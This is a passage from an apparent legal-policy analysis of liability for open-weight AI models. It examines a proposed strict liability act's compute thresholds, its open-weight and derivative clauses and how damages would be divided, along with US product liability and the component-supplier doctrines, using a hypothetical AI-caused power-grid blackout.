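The state's attorney general could seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the violation involves critical infrastructure. The Act does not forbid any conduct, so "violation" presumably means causing a catastrophe. A developer could therefore face an unlimited penalty for an infrastructure failure that killed nobody, but a capped one for a poisoning that killed a thousand people. The attorney general might count each death as a separate violation to seek a larger total penalty.

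One state's law could cover most open releases. The Act applies if a resident suffers the harm, any of the harm happens in the state, or someone accessed the model from within the state. Anyone in the state can download weights from Hugging Face, so the last condition would nearly always hold, even for a disaster abroad. A court would still need authority over the defendant, and the US Constitution limits how far a state can regulate events elsewhere. Victims who won a judgment against a laboratory in Beijing would also have to find assets they could seize.

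The Act voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's liability. Laboratory A could not use its licence to make Company C repay it, but it could still demand an indemnity from Laboratory B if B was also a frontier developer. Taken literally, the clause would also void liability insurance, because an insurer is not a frontier developer and its policy is a promise to indemnify one. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, since it would leave victims with less money to claim. The Act also does not require developers to carry insurance or prove that they could pay, whereas the Price-Anderson Act imposes such a requirement for reactors.

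### Does the open-weight clause narrow or extend liability?

A separate clause makes a frontier developer that publishes weights strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any deployment of the weights or any model derived from them, if the harm occurs within five years of release. The Act's general rule covers "all catastrophic harm" and has no foreseeability test or five-year limit. The Act does not explain how the two rules fit together.

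A developer would argue that the clause replaces the general rule for open-weight models. That reading would narrow liability and give a laboratory that publishes its weights two protections that a closed laboratory lacks. Victims would argue that the clause adds to the general rule by making clear that a developer is liable for other people's deployments and for derivatives that might not count as frontier models themselves.

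Suppose Laboratory A publishes its weights in March 2027, Laboratory B publishes its version in 2030, and the blackout happens in June 2032. If the clause narrows liability, A owes nothing under the Act because more than five years have passed since it published, and B owes the whole sum because it is still within its five years. If the clause only adds to the general rule, both are liable.

The developer has the better argument. The chain of development already includes developers of base models and those that release weights, so the general rule would cover most of what the clause covers. The five-year limit would do almost nothing if liability continued under another clause, and courts prefer to give every part of a statute some effect. The summary also describes the foreseeability test and the five years as if they were the whole rule for open weights. But the victims could point out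 that the clause does not use the word "only", and that the Act's purpose is to give people a remedy. Legislators could end the dispute by adding a few words to confirm either reading.

The foreseeability test may not protect developers much. In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. Laboratory A would not need to have foreseen Laboratory B, Company C or the particular fault. It might only need to have foreseen that a general-purpose model could end up running infrastructure and fail there. The developer's own safety tests would be evidence of what it could foresee. For example, OpenAI's experiment with a malicious version of gpt-oss shows that it had considered misuse, though OpenAI could cite the experiment's reassuring conclusion.

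The harm must occur within the five-year period, but victims have six years from discovering their injury to sue. A developer that published weights in March 2027 could therefore face a new lawsuit in early 2038 over harm that occurred and became known in early 2032. If the victims discovered an illness late, they could sue even later.

### Deaths from many derivatives

The five-year clause covers derivative models, but the twelve-month total for deaths and injuries probably does not add their harm to the original's. That total counts harm from models "developed or controlled by a single frontier AI developer". Laboratory B developed its version, and Laboratory A cannot control it.

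Suppose A's original model causes 40 deaths in a year, in unrelated accidents, and seven derivatives, each made by a different laboratory other than A, cause 10 each. All 110 deaths trace back to A's weights, but no single developer's models caused more than 40, so on the literal reading the deaths do not amount to a catastrophe. If A had made the seven derivatives itself, the same deaths would have passed the threshold. Victims could argue that A "developed" part of every derivative, but the Act lists the maker of a base model and the maker of a later version as separate members of the chain.

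This problem does not arise when a single event is large enough, as with the 120 deaths in the blackout. It may not arise for property damage either, since that total may span several developers. The derivative clause would therefore work best for sudden disasters and worst for gradual harm spread over many versions, and open releases tend to produce many versions.

### Releases made before the law

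The Act would take effect 90 days after enactment unless a legislature chose another period. It does not specify whether it covers weights already published by a developer. American courts generally presume that a statute does not attach new legal consequences to completed events unless the legislature made that intention clear. The US Supreme Court set out this principle for federal law in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). The Act would almost certainly not cover harm that occurred before its effective date.

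The Act would be hard to apply to a model that a developer published before the Act and that causes harm after it. Victims would argue that the harm is the event that counts, since nobody owes anything under the Act until a catastrophe happens. The developer would argue that the release is what counts, because the Act declares releasing a frontier model to be the dangerous activity. The developer's position seems fairer, because a closed laboratory could withdraw an old model during the 90 days, but a developer that had published weights could not recall them.

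### The 10^26 threshold

Engineers can estimate the computing used in a model's main training run by multiplying six by the number of active parameters and the number of tokens it processes. Parameters include the weights, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given piece of text. In many large models, these are a small fraction of the total. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

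Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. To reach 10^26 operations, it would need 10^26 ÷ (6 × 49 billion), or about 340 trillion tokens. Developers of several earlier open-weight models published the figures needed for the same estimate:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405bn | 15.6tn | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
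| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37bn | 14.8tn | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, 2025) | 22bn | 36tn | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | 32bn | 15.5tn | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |

None of them comes close to the threshold of 10^26 operations. If Mistral trained Large 4 on 36 trillion tokens, the highest token count in the table, it used about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or 11% of the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. If 5% of them were active at a time, training on 36 trillion tokens would use 30% of the threshold, and reaching it would take about 119 trillion tokens.

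These estimates are probably too low for recent models because the formula leaves out later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning can use a great deal of computing. The bill refers to the "aggregate computational resources" of a training run but does not specify whether later stages belong to the same run. A developer just above the threshold could claim to have done two smaller runs. California's SB 53 avoids this dispute by explicitly counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

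The threshold therefore probably covers the small open models of companies that also train enormous closed ones, such as OpenAI, but it may miss the strongest open models if their developers have never carried out a training run above it. Moonshot, for example, would owe nothing under the Act for Kimi K3.1 Pro unless it had used more than 10^26 operations on some model. A court would have to get the compute figures from the company.

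Legislators could lower the training compute threshold. If it were 10^25 operations, Llama 3.1 405B would exceed it easily, and Large 4 would exceed it narrowly if it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 would still reach only a third of the threshold. An even lower threshold would cover more developers with few assets, and any fixed threshold becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do as training methods improve each year.

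### Dividing the bill for the blackout

Suppose the blackout's victims prove $2 billion in damages, which includes the $1.4 billion in property losses and an average of $5 million for each of the 120 deaths. Suppose also that Laboratory A and Laboratory B are frontier developers and that the blackout happens within five years of both releases.

The Act would divide responsibility between the two laboratories by causal contribution. A court would consider how much each laboratory's additions to the model's capabilities contributed to the harm, how much each contributed to the way the model was deployed, and how close each one's actions were to the harm in time and function. A built most of the model, but B worked on it more recently. If the court assigned 70% of the responsibility to A and 30% to B, their shares would be $1.4 billion and $0.6 billion.

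If A can pay only $0.5 billion, the victims can collect the remaining $1.5 billion from B. This is $0.9 billion more than B's share. B has a right to recover that amount from A, but A has no money left. Company C owes nothing under the Act.

The outcome changes sharply if one or both laboratories miss the computing threshold:

| Who is a frontier developer? | A pays | B pays | C pays under the Act | Left to ordinary law |
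|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, and both can pay | $1.4bn | $0.6bn | $0 | $0 |
| A and B, but A has only $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $1.5bn | $0 | $0 |
| Only A, which has only $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $0 | $0 | $1.5bn |
| Only B, which can pay in full | $0 | $2.0bn | $0 | $0 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2.0bn |

It is probably common for only A to qualify, because anyone with modest means can fine-tune a published model. B would then owe nothing under the Act, even if it had deliberately removed the safeguards, and A would be liable for the full $2 billion. Only B would qualify if, for example, a large American company adapted a model from a Chinese laboratory that had never crossed the threshold. The American company would then be liable for the entire loss, including the part caused by faults in the original weights.

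If neither laboratory qualifies, the victims get nothing under the Act, even though 120 people have died and the harm passes the catastrophe threshold. They would have to prove their case against A, B or C under ordinary law. At the 30% chance of success assumed earlier, their claims for $2 billion would be worth $600 million on average.

The Act also divides liability without accounting for C's part in the blackout. Even if C could have prevented the blackout by installing a manual override that its own engineers had recommended, the laboratories' shares would still add up to 100%. B might try to recover some of its $1.5 billion from C under ordinary contribution law, since the exemption protects C only from liability "under this Act". B would have to show that C was itself liable to the victims, for example because C had been negligent.

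### Bills that draw the line elsewhere

Some other strict liability bills for AI would treat the three companies differently. The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced, has no catastrophe threshold. It would make the company that first trained a model liable for injuries to people who were not using the model, if the model's conduct would have been negligence, another tort or a crime had a human done the same. The bill covers only models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists a referral to committee in January 2026 as the bill's last action.

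Under the New York bill, Laboratory B would not be liable, because it did not do the initial training. Laboratory A would not be liable if the model's user or anyone who modified the model had intended the conduct that caused the blackout or could reasonably have anticipated it. So if B had removed the safeguards and could reasonably have anticipated that conduct, A would have a defence that it lacks under the ARCH Act. A would also not be liable if the model had met the standard of care for a human grid controller.

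Two bills in the Rhode Island General Assembly would treat some companies that fine-tune models as developers. *H 5224* (2025) would do so if the company's own fine-tuning exceeded set amounts of computing and cost. *H 8052* (2026) defines a developer as anyone who trains a model or fine-tunes an existing one, and the definition sets no minimum. Laboratory B would meet that definition however small it was. This would close the ARCH Act's gap for small modifiers, but it could also expose a hobbyist to a ruinous claim.

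Under a New Jersey bill on chatbots, providers could be liable for injuries to users even after taking all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A business that built a chatbot on somebody else's open weights might well be a provider under the bill, whereas the ARCH Act would exempt it as an integrator. The New Jersey bill has been in the Assembly Appropriations Committee since October.

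In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a federal duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer to rely on existing liability law.

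## Does American product liability cover a model that is given away free?

Under existing American law, the victims of the hypothetical blackout could sue Laboratory A for negligence, product liability, or both. For a product liability claim, they would have to show that A's weights are a product and that A distributed them commercially, even though A charged nothing. American courts have begun to rule on whether AI software is a product, but none appears to have decided whether publishing weights for free counts as commercial distribution.

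### What product liability adds to a negligence claim

The victims would probably allege a design defect, meaning a flaw in how A built the model, which every copy shares. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) reports that most American courts look for such a defect by weighing the design's risks against its benefits. This test is close to asking whether the developer was careless, and Ramakrishnan notes that much of product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests.

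A product liability claim can still be easier to win than a negligence claim. Under a California jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the victim has to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, and that its design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, whereas in a negligence case the burden of proof usually stays with the victim.

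### Is a model a product?

Product liability law developed around physical goods. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Its 1965 summary gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) defines a product as tangible property that someone distributes commercially for use or consumption. Under this Restatement, courts can also treat other things, such as electricity, as products if people distribute and use them in a similar way.

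Courts do not usually apply strict liability to services, because a service depends on human judgement. An architect whose building collapses is liable only for carelessness or deliberate wrongdoing. A company that answers customers' requests from its own servers can argue that it provides a service. A developer that publishes weights would find that harder to argue, because everyone who downloads them gets the same file and can keep it. On this point, a victim may have a better case against an open-weight developer than against a closed one.

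Sharkey thinks tangibility and the distinction between products and services are both poor tests for AI. She would allow a product claim over anything that exposes society to a risk of grave, widespread harm. The blackout would easily meet that test. But the test fits oddly with the rest of product law, which treats a toaster as a product even if it never endangers more than one household.

Courts also tend not to treat ideas and information as products, even when they are sold in a physical object. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to pick and eat. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be different. A chatbot's bad advice resembles the contents of the mushroom book, while a wrong command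 to a power grid is more like a faulty switch.

The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following long conversations with chatbots on the Character A.I. app. The company argued that the app was a service, but in May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held that it was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included having no age check, giving users no way to exclude indecent content, and giving the characters human mannerisms.

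The court was ruling on the company's request to dismiss the case, so it had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and it decided only that most of her claims could continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury or an appeals court had considered the question. Other courts can follow the decision but do not have to. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, had warned that early wins of this kind might give plaintiffs false hope.

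*Garcia* also concerned a finished app that the company itself ran. A laboratory that publishes only weights has no sign-up page where it could check users' ages. But it has some control over a model's mannerisms, which depend partly on training, so part of the court's reasoning could still apply. The distinction between defects and ideas would help the blackout's victims, because they would be suing over what the software did to the grid, not over anything it persuaded a person to believe.

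Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), a Missouri appeals court held that a ride-hailing app was one. In 2023, a federal court in California allowed product liability claims over particular features of social media platforms, while a California state court hearing similar cases held that the platforms were not products but let the negligence claims proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as evidence that courts are extending the design-focused approach from social media to AI. Ramakrishnan considers the law unsettled and thinks the case for classifying models as products is weaker than many scholars suppose.

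The largest group of AI cases has not resolved the question. In February 2026, a judge ordered twelve lawsuits against OpenAI to proceed together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Despite its title, the order, California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), is procedural and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

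A second article, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), predicts that the litigation will rewrite the law on AI products. That is possible, but the prediction is premature. In April, a federal judge let a separate suit continue. It concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after using ChatGPT. The judge doubted that a related state case would resolve the federal one, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). That ruling did not settle ChatGPT's status either.

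### When is a free release commercial?

Many people use ChatGPT without paying, but OpenAI plainly runs it as a business. It is less clear whether a developer is acting as a business when it gives a model's weights away and lets other people run them.

Section 1 of the 1998 Restatement applies to anyone "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products" who supplies a defective one. The words "otherwise distributing" mean that the supplier need not sell the product, but must still be in the business of selling or distributing products. A neighbour who gives away an old ladder is therefore not liable under this section if a rung breaks.

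Under Section 20, distribution without a sale can include leasing or lending products, and supplying them to promote either the products themselves or "some other commercial activity". Suppose a cosmetics company hands out free bottles of a new shampoo to win customers, and the shampoo burns people's scalps. Because the giveaway was promotional, the company is a commercial distributor even though nobody paid.

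Some developers have a similar reason to publish weights. Ramakrishnan mentions a strategy called "commoditizing the complement", in which a company makes one thing cheap or free to raise demand for something else it sells. Nvidia, for example, publishes models and sells the chips that run them. A laboratory might publish weights to attract customers to a paid version on its own servers. Moonshot's licence is more openly commercial, with separate agreements for large hosting companies.

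Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably covers a model released for commercial advantage, although this is not entirely clear. If the developer had no such motive, he thinks product liability almost certainly does not apply. Negligence can apply in either case. In his example, a developer fails to test a model properly, and the model induces a teenager who downloaded it to self-harm. The developer could be liable in negligence unless a court made an exception on policy grounds.

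The Restatement does not specify how strong the commercial motive for a free release has to be, so cases between a sales campaign and a gift are hard to decide. A start-up with no revenue may publish a model to impress investors or recruit engineers. Those are business reasons, but Section 20 refers to promoting a commercial activity, and a company that has not yet sold anything could deny having one. A large company may have several motives at once. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) observe that openness can bring in start-ups and independent researchers, but that technology giants can also use it to entrench their power.

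Courts could avoid these disputes by applying product liability to every release, commercial or not, but Ramakrishnan points out that hobbyists could then be liable for defects they did not create. Suppose a developer with no commercial motive publishes a model that tells users where to find tall buildings nearby even when they have shown clear signs of being suicidal, and a hobbyist builds it into a free application and puts it online. If the developer's lack of commercial motive no longer matters, the hobbyist's should not matter either. Product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution, so the hobbyist could be liable for a death caused by the defect.

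A court could make an exception for hobbyists, who have little influence over the model's design and no customers among whom to spread the cost. Ramakrishnan accepts this but worries that each such exception would make the law less predictable. His example is persuasive against abolishing the commercial test altogether, but less so against a statute that covered non-commercial developers of very large models and expressly left out everyone else, because legislators can draw that line in advance.

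### Choi's comparison with charities

A developer that escapes product liability may still face a negligence claim. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that giving the model to the public should not excuse the developer. According to the paper, special treatment for open-source AI rests on the same theory as charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits by people they had injured.

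American courts once applied this immunity widely, partly to keep damages from using up money donated for good works. A federal appeals court rejected it in *Georgetown College v. Hughes* (1942), a case in which a student nurse at a charitable hospital had pushed a door into another nurse. Most states later abolished or limited the immunity. The arguments against it are that patients need the same care whether or not a hospital makes a profit, and that a charity can buy insurance.

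Choi (2025) had already applied this reasoning to ordinary software in *Tainted Source Code*, which compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under the common law, a donor's generosity makes no difference to liability, although legislatures have added limited protections. Most states, for example, protect suppliers of blood from strict liability, but a blood bank that carelessly skips a test can still be liable for negligence. Ramakrishnan describes a similar position for a non-commercial model release.

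Choi's view is unusual, and he cites a review of legal scholarship on software liability in which no article supported including open-source developers. Much of the sympathy for them comes from cases like XZ Utils, a compression tool that is on most Linux computers and was maintained by one unpaid volunteer. In 2023, after pressure from people using false names, he gave another contributor the power to change the code, and a year later that contributor added a hidden way to break into computers. A court could reasonably expect much more of a laboratory that can afford to train a frontier model than of one tired volunteer, and negligence law allows for the difference because its standard is what was reasonable in the circumstances.

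The comparison with charities supports a duty of care for non-commercial developers, but not strict liability. Once charity hospitals lost their immunity, they had to pay for harm caused by their carelessness, but not for every bad outcome. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) similarly proposes holding open-source AI to the same legal standards as other AI, with a narrow protection for genuine non-commercial research.

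### Public benefit

Defenders of open models argue that everyone gains from them, so the law should not discourage their release. *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024), written for a digital rights group, says that open models let small companies compete and outsiders check for errors. It opposes burdening general-purpose tools merely because someone might misuse them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that making developers liable for other people's misuse or modifications would discourage open releases.

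Negligence law can take these benefits into account, but they do not excuse every omission. Suppose a release brings the public $500 million in benefits, and a $2 million safety test would have prevented $10 million of expected harm. The public would get the $500 million with or without the test, so those benefits do not justify skipping it. They would matter if the developer could prevent the harm only by keeping the weights private. A court would then have to compare the $500 million with all the harm the release was likely to cause.

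According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible, and AI companies may be unable to buy insurance. The richest companies could cover their own losses, but new competitors might be unable to. These problems affect closed models too, so they do not justify a special rule for open ones.

The argument is stronger against strict liability. One traditional reason for making manufacturers strictly liable is that they can raise prices slightly and spread the cost of accidents among their customers. A developer with a paid service can do this, but one that gives its model away and sells nothing cannot, which is a good reason for the law to treat them differently.

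### Loss of control after release

An open-weight developer can also argue that it should not be liable for what happens after it loses control of the model. *Garcia* gives this argument some support. Under the Florida law the court applied, a defendant owes a duty of care if it creates a foreseeable risk and is in a position to control that risk. Character Technologies ran its own app and could change it at any time, but Laboratory A cannot change the copy of its model on Company C's computers.

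But A did control whether to publish the weights and how thoroughly to test them first. Carmakers also lose control of their cars when they sell them, but they still have to test the brakes. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case about a death from anthrax sent through the post, in which Florida's highest court held that a laboratory handling anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. The thief would control the anthrax by the time anyone died, but the laboratory could have prevented the theft.

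Losing control may even mean that a developer should take more care before release. A company that can withdraw a closed model within an hour of finding a fault might reasonably test it less before release than a company that can never withdraw its model. The argument is stronger for the developer's duties after release. If A discovers a fault after publication, a court could expect it to warn users and publish a corrected version, but not to recall copies that it cannot reach. Changes by Laboratory B raise a further difficulty, which falls under the law on component suppliers and modified products.

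### Free speech

The First Amendment protects speech, and some courts have applied it to computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection and that a large damages award would punish it for publishing them.

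The case for protecting weights is weaker than the case for protecting source code. A programmer can read source code and understand its author's method, but nobody can learn much by reading through billions of numbers. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, who support open models, compare publishing only the weights to giving away a finished program without its source code. But researchers do study weights with special tools, so a court might grant weights some protection.

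The law may regulate what code does even when the code is protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did. Negligence and product liability claims over the blackout would likewise concern what the model did when C ran it, not any opinion A expressed by publishing it.

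The defendants in *Garcia* made a different speech argument, which concerned the chatbot's answers. The court would not hold at that stage that the answers were speech, because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together should qualify. A later court could decide otherwise. The argument would be strongest if someone read a model's instructions for damaging an electrical transformer and followed them, since that resembles the mushroom book case. It would be much weaker if software sent a faulty command directly to the grid.

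### Laboratory A with and without a paid service

Suppose Laboratory A publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model on its own servers. In its announcement, A invites businesses to try the free copy and buy the hosted version when they need more capacity. The blackout's victims could argue that the free copy promotes a commercial activity, so A is a commercial distributor under Section 20. If the court also accepted that the weights are a product, the victims could try to prove a design defect without having to prove that A was careless.

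A might reply that C never paid it anything. That should not help A, because a person hurt by a free bottle of shampoo does not need to have bought another bottle to have a claim.

Suppose A is instead a publicly funded research institute with no paid service and no related business. It publishes the same file with the same fault, and the same 120 people die. The product liability claim would almost certainly fail, so the victims would have to prove negligence, for example by showing that A skipped a standard test that would have revealed the fault. Under European law too, a developer's liability can depend on whether it supplied the software in the course of a commercial activity.

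Either claim could cover the deaths and the damaged property, including business property. Factories that lost sales during the blackout but suffered no physical damage would probably recover nothing. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) explains that tort law generally does not make developers pay for purely economic losses from bad code. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should relax this limit where a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

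The outcome is harder to predict if A publishes the weights in March and starts selling access in November. A would say that it had no commercial motive when it released the model. The victims could look for business plans or messages to investors from before March that mention a future paid service. They could also argue that A distributed the model again each time someone downloaded it from A's page. On that view, a copy B downloaded in December could be commercial even if an identical copy downloaded in April was not.

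## Under American law, who pays when an open model is part of a product someone else sells?

Company C never dealt with Laboratory A, but the software C sold to the grid contains A's weights, as modified by Laboratory B. Under a product liability rule that American courts developed for parts like valves and batteries, the seller of a finished product is liable for all of it, including parts other companies made. The maker of a part is liable in only two situations. This rule matters for A and B only if weights are a product and the laboratories distributed them commercially.

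### The component rule

The rule for suppliers is in Section 5 of the 1998 Restatement, which the Supreme Court of California quotes in full in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc* (2016). A supplier is liable if its component is defective and the defect causes the harm. It is also liable if it "substantially participates" in building the component into the product, the combination makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

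Suppose a company sells battery cells to a maker of electric scooters. If a stray piece of metal in a cell starts a fire, the cell company is liable. If the cells are sound but the scooter has no circuit to stop them overcharging, the scooter maker is liable and the cell company is not. The cell company would be liable too if its engineers had played a large part in designing the charging system.

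Without this limit, suppliers would have to check the designs of every company that used their parts. This argument is especially strong for open weights, because Laboratory A does not know who has downloaded its model. California also applies the rule to negligence claims, as the Supreme Court of California explained in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016), so victims could not avoid the rule by alleging that A was careless to let C use a sound model.

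The rule does not protect a supplier whose material injures someone directly. Flavio Ramos, a metal foundry worker, blamed his lung disease on fumes from molten metal and dust from plaster, sand and limestone. The suppliers argued that they had provided only raw materials for someone else's products. The court rejected this defence because Ramos alleged that the materials themselves had harmed him while he used them as the suppliers intended. Similarly, if a grid's own engineers ran A's weights directly and followed the model's answers, A probably could not call its model a component of another product. The victims would still have to prove that the model was defective.

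### Foreseeing a dangerous use

The developer of a general-purpose model can foresee that somebody will connect it to dangerous equipment, but under the Supreme Court of California's *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), that alone does not make a supplier liable. Patrick O'Neil supervised repairs in the engine and boiler rooms of a Navy ship in the 1960s and later died of a cancer caused by asbestos. His family sued the companies that made the ship's valves and pumps. But the asbestos he breathed in came from insulation and replacement parts that other companies had supplied, and the valves and pumps did not need asbestos to work. The court held that the companies were not liable, even if they could have foreseen the danger. It noted that a broader rule would require makers of matches to warn people about dynamite.

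The court kept two exceptions, one for a supplier that substantially participated in creating the dangerous combination and one for a supplier whose own product contributed substantially to the harm. An earlier California case concerned power tools for grinding metal. The toxic dust came from the metal and the grinding discs, but the tools had no other use and always produced dust. A general-purpose model is more like O'Neil's valves, because it has many harmless uses. A version that someone trained only to break into computers would be more like the grinding tools.

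The U.S. Supreme Court's *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) went further than *O'Neil* on equipment that did need asbestos. The manufacturers delivered pumps, blowers and turbines, often without asbestos, and the Navy added it later. The Court held, six to three, that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part that is likely to make the combination dangerous and the manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will recognise the danger. The Court rejected liability based on foreseeability alone and expressly limited its decision to maritime law.

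Sharkey reads *DeVries* as support for making AI developers liable for some changes other people make to their models. Her example is an image generator whose developer learns that users are fine-tuning it to make illegal deepfakes. The developer might have to warn people or build in safeguards. This stretches the decision, because the turbines needed asbestos to work as intended, but an image generator works without that fine-tuning. *DeVries* fits better where a developer publishes a model that is useless until somebody trains it further, and knows that the necessary training tends to make it dangerous.

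### Warnings to knowledgeable buyers

California courts have also limited what suppliers of raw materials owe to the users of finished products. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued a company that had supplied the silicone compounds. The court held that a supplier has no duty to warn such users if the material is not inherently dangerous, the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer changes it substantially during manufacturing, and the supplier has only a limited role in creating the finished product.

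Laboratory A could meet some of these conditions, since it had no role in C's product. But C may have put the weights into its software without changing them. A court might also hesitate to compare a model to a bulk material, because a model has abilities that C did not create and may not understand.

If the material is dangerous in itself, the supplier must warn about it. Under *Webb*, the supplier can leave it to a buyer to pass the warning on if two conditions are met. The supplier must have adequately warned the buyer, or have known that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others.

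William Webb, a warehouseman and driver, handled asbestos cement pipe and developed the same cancer as O'Neil. The pipe's maker, Johns-Manville, knew a great deal about asbestos. Special Electric, which had brokered some of the asbestos, argued that such an expert buyer needed no warning. The defence failed because Special Electric had not shown that it actually and reasonably relied on Johns-Manville to warn people like Webb, according to HarrisMartin's *Calif. Supreme Court Adopts Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine*. The jury had put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville, 18% on Special Electric and 33% on others.

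A developer of open weights would find it hard to use this defence. C may be an expert on power grids and still not know about a particular flaw in A's model. Even if A described the flaw on its download page, C got the model from B's page, and B might have left the description out. A would also struggle to show that it relied on C, a company it had never heard of. In A's favour, courts consider whether a supplier could have warned users directly, and A had no practical way to reach the grid's engineers.

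### What is a defect in a general-purpose model?

The component rule depends on whether the weights were defective when they left A. One kind of defect is a departure from the intended design, as when a bottle is made too weak and explodes. With a model, the file might be corrupted during upload, so that users get something different from what A tested. A missing warning can also be a defect.

Design is harder to judge, because the same weights can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. Suppose a model gives a badly wrong answer once in every 100,000 requests. Someone who asks it for help with ten emails a day would see one about every 27 years, while a grid program that sends it 10,000 requests a day would get one about every ten days. A could argue that every model makes occasional mistakes, and that the real defect was C's decision to act on the answers without checking them.

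California courts consider a product's design defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, or if victims show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Ordinary consumers have no clear expectation about how often a model should misread data from a power grid, so the victims would probably have to rely on the comparison of risks and benefits. Their case would be much stronger if they could identify a particular flaw and a way to remove it, such as an extra round of training.

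The Restatement's commentary states that a basic raw material like sand or gravel cannot have a defective design. Laboratory A could not rely on this, because it chose the data and methods that gave the model its behaviour. A warning also would not normally excuse A for leaving in a dangerous flaw it could reasonably have fixed.

Product liability law also has a malfunction doctrine, under which a jury can sometimes infer a defect from the way a product failed. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar doctrine in negligence for cases where a model's behaviour closely resembles a crime or a deliberate wrong, or plainly falls short of the safety that people can legitimately expect. The doctrine would help the blackout's victims more against C than against A, because a wrong command to the grid suggests that C's product was defective, but the fault could have been in A's weights, B's training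 or C's code.

### Does helping an integrator make the developer liable?

If the weights were sound, A would be liable under the component rule only if it had substantially participated in C's integration. Publishing weights is very unlikely to be enough. One example of participation in the Restatement's commentary is helping to redesign the finished product to accept the component. Technical advice about the component does not count by itself, so general documentation and sample code would probably not make A liable.

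*O'Neil* discusses an earlier California case, *DeLeon* (1983), in which a supplier did much more. A company had designed a bin for a specific place in a factory, and its designer had visited the site without noticing a rotating shaft overhead. A worker cleaning the bin caught her arm in the shaft. The court let her claim against the bin's maker go forward because the maker had taken part in the design. Laboratory A would be in a similar position if its engineers spent three months at C's offices deciding which switches the model could operate.

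A court's decision would be harder to predict if A published a ready-made program for connecting its model to industrial equipment, and C copied it. A would have designed part of the integration without speaking to C. The victims could also argue that the program itself was a defective component, which would not require them to prove participation.

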